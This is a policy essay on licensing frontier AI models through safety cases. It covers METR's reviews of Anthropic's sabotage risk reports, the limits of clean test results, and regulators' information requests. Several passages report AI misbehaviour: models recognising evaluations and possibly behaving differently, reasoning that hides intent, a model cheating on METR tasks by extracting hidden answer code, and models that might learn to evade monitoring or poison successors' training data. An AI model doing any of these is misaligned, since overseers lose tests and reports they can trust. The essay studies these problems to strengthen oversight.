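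Multiplying the reviewer's confidence in each claim can lower the total just because a developer divides its argument more carefully. If the developer splits its claim about the exercises into two, and the reviewer is 95% sure of each, the total drops from 77% to about 74%, even though the model has not changed. Bloomfield and Rushby allow reviewers to correct for this by hand, but that makes the number depend on the reviewer's opinion again. They also say reviewers should use these calculations mainly for less critical systems, which would exclude most frontier models.

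The numbers are still useful for finding the weakest claim. If the reviewer is only 60% sure of the shutdown plan and 95% sure of each of the other four claims, the product is about 49%. Raising one of the stronger claims to 99% would bring it to about 51%, whereas raising the shutdown plan to 90% would bring it to about 73%. The developer can use this comparison to decide what to work on next, even if nobody trusts the totals.

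### Remaining doubts and written reasons

Some doubts will remain after the review, and a reviewer who accepts one is supposed to consider how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. Barrett and colleagues point out that this may be impossible for new kinds of attack, because people can't estimate the damage from an attack they haven't thought of. When no estimate is possible, the reviewer should say so in the decision instead of inventing a figure.

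The official should explain in writing which claims they accepted and on what evidence, which doubts remain, and why those doubts are or are not acceptable. In the example, the official might accept the claim about the exercises because outside specialists chose them, and accept the shutdown plan only because the regulator could order a shutdown itself. If the developer later objected to that power, anyone could see from the explanation that the approval depended on it.

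The reasons should also distinguish a false claim from one the developer has not shown to be true. Either may lead to a refusal, but the developer can fix the second problem with better evidence, often after a formal question from the regulator.

### The Nimrod safety case

Officials and developers can go through all of these steps without learning anything. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence finished a safety case for the RAF's Nimrod fleet in 2005. In September 2006, a Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board.

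The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the crash for the government and published the Nimrod Review in 2009. He found that the people who drew up the safety case had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Their work became a paperwork exercise to confirm this assumption, and it failed to deal with serious fire hazards in the design. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the danger and prevented the crash.

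Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety" and warn that AI safety cases could have the same problem. An AI developer that has released several models without a disaster has a similar reason to assume the next one is safe, and a commercial reason to finish the paperwork quickly.

### Arguing the case for risk

One remedy is to assign someone to attack the safety case. Barrett and colleagues recommend using critics inside the company who did not help write it, then outsiders. They compare this to a trial, where the biases of the prosecution and the defence partly cancel out. They also cite an outside review of a missile defence system, which found that it could launch a missile by accident. According to someone involved, it helped that the reviewers had no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe.

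In 2024, Joshua Clymer and colleagues proposed that regulators review a "risk case" alongside the developer's safety case. In the cyber example, a separate team would argue that a novice could shut down a water company with the model's help, and the developer would have to respond. The regulator could then compare the two arguments instead of searching for gaps in the developer's.

Feakins and colleagues are sceptical, saying that safety authorities, including the Ministry of Defence, have already considered and rejected risk cases. But they note that those risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, as Haddon-Cave had recommended. The rejection is therefore weak evidence on whether a regulator should hear both sides.

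Their other complaint, that Clymer and colleagues discuss the idea only briefly, is more damaging. The biases would cancel out only if the two sides were fairly evenly matched, and critics without access to the model would be at as much of a disadvantage as the citizens' groups at Oyster Creek. A regulator that wanted a serious risk case would probably have to pay for it and give the people writing it the same access as its own reviewers.

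### METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report

AI developers have already let outsiders review some of their safety arguments. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a very low but not fully negligible risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions by the model itself that contribute to a later catastrophe. Its three main claims were that Opus 4 was unreliable at long, complex tasks, could not reliably hide its reasoning during such tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals. The report also examined nine ways sabotage could happen, such as a model poisoning its successors' training data.

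METR spent about two months on its review. According to its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR staff saw the unredacted report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, sample data from tests of the model's behaviour, and the evidence behind an earlier decision that Opus 4 was below one of Anthropic's capability thresholds. METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions to confirm, including that there was no known reason why the model's written reasoning would look misleadingly innocent.

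That checklist produced the most useful result of the review. If a developer penalises a model for writing down bad intentions during training, the model may learn to stop writing them down while still acting on them. Anthropic first answered that this pressure on the model's reasoning had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that it might not have been, and revised parts of its report. The first answer could have been an honest mistake, but a reviewer who accepted it would have missed the problem.

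METR disagreed with Anthropic mainly about hidden reasoning. Anthropic argued that any deceptive motive would probably have shown up in what the model wrote. METR replied that a simple habit, such as behaving well when a situation looks like a test, might not require any written reasoning. If so, the behavioural tests would be weaker evidence than Anthropic claimed.

An earlier version of METR's review listed 6 significant issues and 17 minor ones, and the final version listed 3 significant and 9 minor. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4's abilities were limited.

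METR's review had limits. METR could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of its computing power use, and interviewed only one employee to check the company's answers. Anthropic also reviewed the document before publication, although it made no changes. A licensing regulator would need legal powers to get this information, because the next developer might be less cooperative.

### Outside reviews in 2026

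In early 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. But it rated itself "uncertain" about one of the four main claims, that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide bad goals from Anthropic's tests. METR expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial.

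The review also questioned a survey that Anthropic used as its main evidence on the model's ability to work independently. Anthropic had asked 16 employees whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. Three thought this was likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic contacted those five again and then reported that none of the 16 believed it.

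The same survey was the main evidence for another Anthropic report, which argued that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research and development was very low. In May, METR (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". A bigger problem was that the lowest answer available was a chance of less than 50%, so someone who thought there was a 45% chance would have appeared to support Anthropic's conclusion. The survey's title and wording may also have encouraged low answers.

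METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's evidence was not enough to show that the risk was very low. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and because people had used Opus 4.6 for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of science.

This is the difference between a false claim and an unproven one. A licensing official judging the application by its contents would have refused it or asked for more, even while believing that the model was safe. The official would also have had less evidence than METR did, because nobody can observe months of public use before a model's first release. Even a good record in use is weaker evidence than it seems. It can rule out common failures but not rare ones, and the Nimrod crashed despite a much longer record.

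METR gave separate ratings for the quality of the reasoning, the adequacy of the information and its own agreement with each claim. This format would be useful to a regulator, because a single verdict would have hidden that METR reached Anthropic's conclusion through different reasoning.

Anthropic had the right to veto publication of both 2026 reviews but did not use it, though METR reworded one minor point in the first to protect confidential information. A separate METR pilot, which assessed several companies, gave them no right to approve its industry-level report. Even so, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) said the pilot "was not designed to provide robust accountability".

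Developers also still largely control whether a review happens. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) says that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an outside review of the company's August 2026 risk report but had not done so. Outsiders can review what a company publishes without being asked, as MCNAIR (2026) did with Anthropic's judgment about the chemical and biological risks of Claude Mythos 5.1. It urged Anthropic to develop new tests with third parties and carry out independent risk assessments. As far as its reviewers knew, Anthropic had not introduced a new automated test for the more serious of its two risk levels since May.

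## What test results can and cannot prove

Independent reviewers can catch a badly designed test, but even a good test that finds no failures proves less than it seems to. If specialists attack a model's safeguards 1,000 times and never get through, the safeguards may be perfect, or they may fail once in every 2,000 attempts. The official needs to know how high the failure rate could still be.

### The arithmetic of a clean result

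Let *p* be the chance that the safeguards fail on any one attempt. The chance that they hold for *n* independent attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. By convention, the upper limit on *p* is the value at which such a long clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

When *p* is small, taking logarithms turns this into *n* × *p* ≈ 3, so the limit is about 3/*n*. After 1,000 attempts with no successful attack, the limit is about 0.3%. If people make 100,000 attempts per year on the released model, the test result is compatible with as many as about 300 successful attacks per year.

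The specialists would need about 30,000 attempts without a failure to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, and about 3 billion to show that it is below 1 in a billion. If one attempt fails, the upper limit on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of attempts, so they would need about 47,000 attempts to show a rate below 1 in 10,000.

The rule assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble real use. If a testing team generates 30,000 prompts from ten templates, those prompts may provide little more evidence than ten independent attempts.

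### Why testing cannot establish extreme reliability

Aviation engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did because their target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer with that chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would shorten the average wait for the first failure to 114 years.

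Extrapolating from the faults that engineers have already fixed does not help much. In one experiment, a program's failure rate fell from 98% of inputs after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes. But the later faults appear so rarely that finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli's most relevant warning for AI is that backups may not fail independently. Two filters that each miss 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests would together miss only 1 in a million if their misses were independent. But the filters may share a weakness, as may two backup arguments in a safety case. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of the same program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In one of Butler and Finelli's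 examples, a century of testing would probably miss a shared fault that made a system hundreds of times less reliable than its designers believed.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) argues that testing alone cannot show that software is extremely reliable, so engineers must either accept a less demanding requirement or rely on other evidence. If software has run for 1,000 hours without failing, and nobody knows anything else about it, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000. Anyone who expects it to last a million hours needs strong reasons besides the test.

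Littlewood and Strigini considered several possible reasons:

- **Track record.** If a developer's method has succeeded *n* times out of *n*, the chance that it succeeds next time is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Eight safe models would give 90% confidence in the ninth, provided that it was similar to the others.
- **Small changes to a simple, trusted design.** This works best when engineers understand how the parts interact.
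- **Mathematical proof.** A proof can show that a program matches its specification, but the specification may be wrong about the world.
- **Separate safety mechanisms.** British nuclear guidelines told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands, which pushed designers to add independent backups.

A new frontier model does badly on the first three. It may differ from its predecessors in the very abilities that worry the regulator, nobody fully understands its parts, and nobody can write a mathematical specification of "does not help terrorists". An AI regulator could more easily copy the nuclear guideline by refusing to credit any single filter with stopping more than, say, 99.9% of dangerous requests, whatever the developer's tests showed.

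Combining different kinds of evidence raises confidence, but Littlewood and Strigini did not think it could close the gap. They still held that view in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), but denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can show. The limit depends on the system and the evidence. They also said society could accept a less strict requirement, at least early in a system's life, if people recognised this as a political decision about risk. A regulator could make that decision openly for AI, which seems better than setting a one-in-ten-million limit and then accepting evidence that cannot support it.

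### Where AI tests break the assumptions

The 3/*n* rule assumes that dangerous requests arrive at random, but attackers look for the one that works. Suppose one prompt in a million gets past a model's safeguards. A test of 30,000 random prompts would have a 97% chance of missing it. Once somebody finds the prompt and posts it online, it may work for everyone who copies it.

Ordinary use also differs from the test. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that engineers could not predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. People will use a popular AI model with tools, documents and languages that its testers never tried.

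Differences between testing and use can also make a model look more capable than it is. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI ran new tests because of concerns that the model's exposure to these flaws had affected the results.

Testers may also fail to draw out a model's full ability, which is a particular problem for an inability argument. A developer that reports only its model's first attempt has given very little evidence that the model can't do better.

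### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave differently because it recognises that someone is testing it. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) showed 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. Each model's score was how often it rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones.

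These scores measure a model's ability to recognise a test when asked, and it may not do so unprompted. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on what models notice spontaneously, assuming the models answered honestly, but nobody has tested that assumption.

Another method is to count how often a model mentions in its written reasoning that it may be in a test. According to Anthropic figures that Li and colleagues cite, this rate rose from 20% to 80% during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. But *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) found rates below 5% in every condition for 11 of 15 models. A low rate is only mildly reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

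Evidence is also mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts Anthropic's finding that suppressing Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness of tests made it more likely to misbehave in some scenarios. But Knecht and colleagues found that adding or removing such statements had little effect on the answers of open-weight reasoning models, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). A model that notices a test is therefore not necessarily changing its behaviour because of it.

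A clean test result is less informative if the model might have recognised the test. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has some dangerous tendency. If a dangerous model would misbehave in the test 90% of the time, a clean result lowers the official's estimate to about 1%. If it would usually recognise the test and misbehave only 10% of the time, a clean result lowers the estimate only to about 9%. More tests of the same kind would not help much, because the model would recognise those too.

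Evaluators have run into this problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often said it was in a test. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-6 Astra before release, said that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests did not provide "substantial evidence" in either direction, according to Transformer. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

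### METR's three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

A capable model can also spoil a test by cheating. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do software tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

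The result depended on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

Each way of scoring the attempts in which the model cheated has a drawback. Counting them as failures could understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to solve those tasks honestly. Excluding them removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks. Counting them as successes credits the model with software skills it may not have, although finding a way around the rules is also a skill that might worry a regulator.

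METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. If a licence required a time horizon below 24 hours, Sol would pass on the first estimate and fail on the other two. Even the first estimate has a range that extends well above 24 hours. With results this uncertain, neither a developer that had to prove its model was below the limit nor a government that had to prove it was above the limit could do so.

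METR still judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks. It relied on other test scores that OpenAI supplied and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. That conclusion is reasonable, but METR's own measurement did not establish it, so a licensing official should record it as expert judgment.

### A biology trial that neither side could rely on

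The best public experiment on whether AI helps novices with dangerous biology has the same problem. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet and AI models (77 people) or the internet alone (76). Over eight weeks, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff assessing the results did not know who had used AI.

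Three of the tasks formed the core sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial was too small to show that AI gave novices no help, though a developer might summarise it that way. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the group without AI to succeed. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect if AI had doubled the odds of finishing.

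Some results also suggested that AI helped. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group finished about six days sooner. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have reduced success by about a quarter or multiplied it by more than two and a half.

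The estimate gives an 85% chance that AI helped at all. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, it also gives roughly a 13% chance that AI at least doubled the success rate. What this proves depends on the claim, the standard of proof and who bears the burden:

| Who must prove it | Claim | Chance that it is true | Proven at 95% confidence? | Proven if "more likely than not" is enough? |
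|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | AI does not help | 15% | No | No |
| Developer | AI less than doubles success | 87% | No | Yes |
| Government | AI helps | 85% | No | Yes |
| Government | AI at least doubles success | 13% | No | No |

At 95% confidence, neither side can prove its case, so the side with the burden of proof loses. The developer cannot get its licence if it has to prove there is no uplift, and the government cannot stop the release if it has to prove there is. Under the weaker standard, the outcome depends on how much help the requirement counts as uplift. The government wins if any help counts, and the developer wins if only a doubling does.

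The government should not be too confident of its 85%, because Hong and colleagues devised the pooled analysis after seeing how few people had finished, and the result for the outcome they had chosen in advance slightly favored the opposite conclusion. A larger trial would be more useful to both sides. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 300 people in each group, about four times as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate.

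A larger trial of the same models would still be out of date. Participants used models from mid-2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, with GPT-5 added partway through. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Later models may give better help, and a determined group might use them more skilfully than the participants. Forty percent of the participants never uploaded an image for the AI to examine. But the researchers had the models' safety classifiers switched off, so an ordinary customer might have received less help.

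### Evidence to set beside the tests

A developer that cannot argue its model is incapable of serious harm needs evidence about the model's safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats three models as highly capable in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, and it relies on safeguards. Developers can test a filter against thousands of attacks much more cheaply than they can run a laboratory trial. A simple filter is also less likely than a frontier model to detect a test and change its behaviour.

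Attackers will keep looking for gaps in a model's safeguards after the tests end. OpenAI says that Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests from real users and from people hired to attack it. This comparison is good evidence of progress, but a regulator would also need to know how often Astra's safeguards fail.

Monitoring records come from real use, so they partly avoid the problem of models recognising tests. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI's monitoring had caught Sol misbehaving inside the company and that OpenAI had shared the incidents. METR reasoned that a system able to catch cheating and concealment would probably also catch something worse. If a later model's record showed no incidents, that could be more worrying than a few, because the model might have learned to evade the monitoring. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers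 whether training may have suppressed evidence of worse problems. An official could ask the developer to plant fake incidents and see how many its monitoring finds.

A limited release produces a lot of evidence quickly. If 1,000 approved customers each send 100 requests per day, that is 3 million requests in a month. If none of them led to a failure, the 3/*n* rule would give a failure rate below about one in a million for requests like theirs. However, approved customers are unlikely to resemble criminals. A customer who did get help with a weapon also would not report it, so the developer can claim there were no failures only if it had a good way of detecting them.

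Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* trained simple detectors on this activity in six models, and in all six the detectors could separate test prompts from real ones to some extent. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. An official could ask for the same adjustment on an applicant's model and compare the test results with and without it.

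These methods require access to the model's internals. Outside evaluators of commercial models often lack that access, but a licensing authority could demand it. The methods are also still unreliable. At best, the detectors scored above 0.7 on the scale where guessing gives 0.5, so they would make many mistakes. Hua and colleagues also knew what behaviour they had trained into their model, whereas a regulator would not know what to look for.

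An official who combines several kinds of evidence should check whether one fault could undermine them all. If the developer's tests and monitoring both rely on reading the model's written reasoning, a model that has learned to make that reasoning look harmless would pass both.

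## How regulators ask for more evidence

Most safety regulators can respond to a gap in a safety case by sending the applicant a request for information, which is a formal question asked when the evidence does not yet support a decision to approve or refuse the model. Asking takes time, and the default outcome determines who bears the burden of the delay. If the product needs a licence before it can be sold, it stays off the market until the applicant answers, but if it is already on sale, the public bears the risk in the meantime.

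### A nuclear request from start to finish

In its rules, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) encourages future applicants to confer with staff as early as possible in their planning, according to the NRC's *NRR Office Instruction LIC-116*. When an application arrives, staff carry out an acceptance review to check whether it is complete enough to examine. They don't assess the reactor's safety at this stage, but they can turn the application away if major parts are missing.

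Under the NRC's *Processing Requests for Additional Information* (2021), a reviewer normally drafts as much of the agency's safety evaluation as the evidence allows before sending any questions. The reviewer leaves "holes" where evidence is missing, then writes questions to fill them. This is a good practice because a reviewer who can finish the evaluation without an answer has no reason to ask for it.

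Each question has three parts: the rule the applicant must satisfy, the problem with the application, and the information that would resolve it. In one of the NRC's examples, a company claims that 11 radioactive substances will not be present in the air where it handles spent fuel, although the plant's current safety report lists them in very low quantities. The reviewer cites the rules on radiation exposure, explains that high concentrations could increase workers' doses or complicate refuelling, and asks how the company reached its conclusion.

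An NRC project manager sends the company a draft of the question and offers a call to clarify it. The company may not use a private call to test answers on staff, because any discussion of technical substance must be public. The final question normally follows within five business days of the call, and the NRC publishes it with any secrets removed.

The company usually has 30 days to answer. Branch chiefs can allow up to 60, and division managers must approve any longer extension, after considering whether the delay would disrupt the agency's schedule. If the company doesn't answer by the agreed date, the NRC may deny the application.

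Each technical branch is supposed to ask only one round of questions. Division managers must agree to a second round, and staff first have to consider whether a public meeting, a call or an audit would work better. In an audit, staff can read the company's internal files but should not keep them. If they want to rely on something they read, they ask the company to submit it formally. Sometimes a yes-or-no question is enough, such as when two parts of an application give different figures for the same calculation.

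Staff can exceed the limit on rounds if the application is complex or the first answer missed the point. But the NRC also warns them that they are not responsible for constructing the applicant's technical justification through their questions. Without that warning, a regulator could end up writing much of a weak applicant's safety case and then reviewing its own work.

These rules respond partly to complaints that the agency was inefficient. NRC's *Internal Audit of Request for Additional Information Process* (2017) examined a sample of questions from 2016 to see whether staff had followed the guidance. In 2021, the agency's inspector general found that staff who licensed spent fuel facilities had an inconsistent understanding of how risk should affect their questions. Under the 2021 instruction, staff should not aim for "zero risk". They may choose not to ask more about a minor risk if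 the company has addressed the relevant requirement, but they have to ask if the company ignored it.

Applicants also cause some of the repetition. In the NRC's *Expectations for Licensee's Responses to Improved Technical Specification (ITS) Conversion*, staff complained that a company's supplement was unclear or incomplete and did not address their editorial points.

An AI regulator could use the same three-part form. For the earlier example of a model that its developer considers too weak to help novice hackers, a request might contain:

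- **Rule:** The developer must show that the model gives novices no meaningful help with a serious cyberattack.
- **Problem:** The testing software cut off several sessions early, so the novices' average score of 5 out of 40 may be too low. The safety case depends on the score being below 7.
- **Information needed:** Results and transcripts from a rerun of the interrupted sessions, using the same version of the model.

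The developer could answer this request in a few pages. If the official had asked for "further assurance about cyber risk", the developer might have sent hundreds of pages without rerunning any sessions.

### Other regulators' clocks, rounds and silences

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation sorts its questions by seriousness when it assesses a reactor design. A regulatory query is a request for clarification and doesn't necessarily mean that anything is wrong. A regulatory observation identifies a possible shortfall that will take new work to resolve, and a regulatory issue is a shortfall serious enough to prevent approval. These labels are more informative than the number of questions, because an applicant with 500 queries may be closer to approval than one with a single issue.

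The British office can also grant interim approval while issues remain unresolved. It did this in 2011 for Westinghouse's AP1000 design, which had 51 issues outstanding. Westinghouse paused the work until it had a prospective British customer, and full approval followed in 2017.

The FDA sends information requests while it reviews a drug. If the evidence still falls short at the end of the review, the FDA declines to approve the application in its present form and sends a complete response letter listing the deficiencies. Australia's offshore regulator, NOPSEMA, can ask for further written information before it accepts or rejects an operator's safety case.

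| Regulator | Does the clock stop? | How many rounds? | What does silence mean? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NRC | Not automatically, though a late answer can delay the schedule | Normally one per technical branch | The agency may deny the application |
| Office for Nuclear Regulation (designs) | There is no statutory clock | No fixed limit | The design does not get its approval |
| FDA | Not for an information request; a major late submission can add three months, and a complete response letter ends the review cycle | No fixed limit, since the company can resubmit | After a year without a resubmission, the agency may treat the application as withdrawn |
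| NOPSEMA | It normally has 90 days for a new safety case, but can tell the operator that it needs longer | No fixed limit | It decides on the safety case it has, and can reject it |

In all four systems, an applicant that stops answering the regulator's questions cannot get approval just by waiting. The FDA's letter seems the best model for a frontier AI licence. It gives the company a definite decision and a list of what is missing, and the agency can send it without finding that the drug is dangerous. Open-ended questioning can leave an applicant waiting for months without a decision it could challenge.

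### NuScale and Oklo

Two American reactor companies had very different experiences when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) asked them for more evidence. NuScale applied at the end of 2016 to certify a small reactor design. Its application was about 12,000 pages long, and the company said it had spent more than $500 million and 2 million hours of labour preparing it. NuScale also made more than 2 million pages of supporting material available for NRC audits. The NRC accepted the application in March 2017, finished its safety review in August 2020 and certified the design in early 2023.

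Critics of the NRC can reasonably say that six years is too long for a reactor module that produces 50 megawatts, about a twentieth of a large plant's output. But much of the $500 million presumably paid for engineering that NuScale needed anyway, rather than for answering questions.

The review also found real problems. In 2020, the NRC's independent advisory committee was concerned that water with too little boron, which absorbs neutrons, could collect outside the core during some accidents. If that water flowed back into the core, it might restart the chain reaction. NuScale changed the design. The NRC left three other issues for whoever later applied to build a plant, including whether the steam generator tubes could withstand unstable water flow.

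Part of the delay probably came from going first. The NRC approved a more powerful version of the design in May 2025, less than two years after accepting the application for it.

Oklo applied in March 2020 to build and operate a 1.5-megawatt reactor in Idaho. The NRC accepted the application in June and planned to settle some basic questions first, including what the worst credible accident was and which parts of the plant mattered for safety. In January 2022, it denied the application because Oklo had repeatedly failed to provide enough information on them. The denial was "without prejudice", so Oklo could apply again.

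One interpretation is that Oklo did not prepare adequately. A company that wants to run a reactor should be able to describe the worst accident the reactor could have, and the NRC gave Oklo more than a year and a half to do so. The other interpretation is that the NRC judged a tiny reactor of an unusual type using habits it had formed while reviewing large water-cooled plants, and that the pandemic made it harder to resolve misunderstandings in person.

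The first reading is the better defence of the denial. The NRC found that Oklo, which had the burden of proof, had not shown the reactor was safe. It did not find that the reactor was dangerous. The agency still deserves some criticism, because an acceptance review is supposed to catch gaps this basic. If it had rejected the application in June 2020, Oklo would have had a clear answer about 19 months sooner.

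Since then, the US government has tried to speed up nuclear licensing. An executive order of May 2025 required the NRC to adopt fixed deadlines, including no more than 18 months for a final decision on a new reactor. NuScale's first safety review took more than twice that long. Under the order, the NRC should pause a deadline only if the applicant is at fault, and caps on the hourly fees it charges applicants are meant to enforce the deadlines. The NRC's *Establishment and Management of Fixed Fee Caps* (2026) guides staff in applying the caps and took effect on 25 August 2026.

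The caps limit how much extra questions can cost an applicant, which is an improvement. But a deadline does not settle what staff should do if they are still unsure when time runs out. If the burden of proof stays with the applicant, strict deadlines should lead to more denials like Oklo's. If they lead only to more approvals, staff are probably resolving doubts in the applicant's favour.

### When asking beats deciding

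An official can also use the formula for choosing between approval and refusal to decide when to ask for another test. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model is unsafe, that approving an unsafe model would cause a loss of 99 (*L*), and that refusing a safe one would cause a loss of 1 (*D*). The expected loss is 4.95 from approval (5% of 99) and 0.95 from refusal (95% of 1), so the official should refuse if those are the only choices.

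Now add a test that costs 0.2, including the cost of the delay. It catches 90% of unsafe models and wrongly fails 10% of safe ones. The official will approve the model if it passes and refuse it if it fails. The expected cost has three parts:

- An unsafe model passes: 5% × 10% × 99 = 0.495
- A safe model fails: 95% × 10% × 1 = 0.095
- The test itself: 0.2

The total is 0.79, so asking for more evidence is better than refusing. A pass reduces the chance that the model is unsafe from 5% to about 0.6%, which is below the 1% limit for these losses.

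Small changes can reverse the result:

| Case | Expected cost of asking | Expected cost of the best immediate decision | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.79 | 0.95 (refuse) | Ask |
| The test takes twice as long and costs 0.4 | 0.99 | 0.95 (refuse) | Refuse |
| The test catches only 80% of unsafe models | 1.29 | 0.95 (refuse) | Refuse |
| The chance that the model is unsafe is 20% | 2.26 | 0.80 (refuse) | Refuse |
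| The chance that the model is unsafe is 0.2% | 0.32 | 0.20 (approve) | Approve |

With the original test, asking for more evidence is the best choice only if the chance that the model is unsafe is between about 0.3% and 6.5%. Below that range, the test costs more than the expected harm it prevents. Above it, even a pass would leave too much doubt to approve the model, so the official should refuse without asking for the test.

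The same arithmetic gives some support for limiting the number of rounds. If the model passes the first test, a second that is equally accurate and independent of the first would reduce the total expected loss from 0.79 to about 0.60. A third would add more to the total than it would remove. But a model that recognises one test may recognise similar ones, so the regulator should ask for a different kind of evidence in the second round.

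The weak point of the calculation is the test's accuracy. At a cost of 0.2, the test is worth running only if it catches at least 87% of unsafe models, and nobody could tell whether a new test catches 90% or 85%, because developers have few models known to be dangerous to try it on. They could deliberately train dangerous behaviour into copies of a model and see how many the test catches, though behaviour that arises by accident may be harder to find.

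### The EU's powers to ask, test and order

The EU does not license frontier AI, but it has powers to demand evidence. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* ranks these powers among the most far-reaching that any government has claimed over frontier AI.

Under *Article 91* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can ask a developer for the documents it must keep and any other information necessary to check its compliance. Like the NRC, the Commission has to give a legal basis, a purpose, a description of what it needs and a deadline. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can start with an informal "structured dialogue". Kodama and Chen note that a company that declines to sign the Code of Practice may get more requests, because the AI Office knows less about how it complies.

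Under the European Commission's text of *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so if the developer's answers are insufficient. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel, without first finding the answers insufficient.

Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can tell a developer to comply with its duties, add safeguards, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can order safeguards if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. An evaluation that leaves the Commission unsure may not meet that test. A developer can also offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding.

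Under the European Commission's text of *Article 101*, a developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the maximum would be €1.5 billion. But the model can normally stay on sale while the Commission waits for an answer, whereas a reactor company that doesn't answer the NRC may never get its licence.

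That difference can make asking a worse choice than it was in the licensing example. Keep the same 5% chance and the same losses, and suppose that the test is free but the model stays on sale until the result arrives. If a tenth of the model's potential harm happens in that time, the expected cost of asking is about 1.03:

- An unsafe model does harm before the result: 5% × 9.9 = 0.495
- An unsafe model passes and does the remaining harm: 5% × 10% × 89.1 = 0.446
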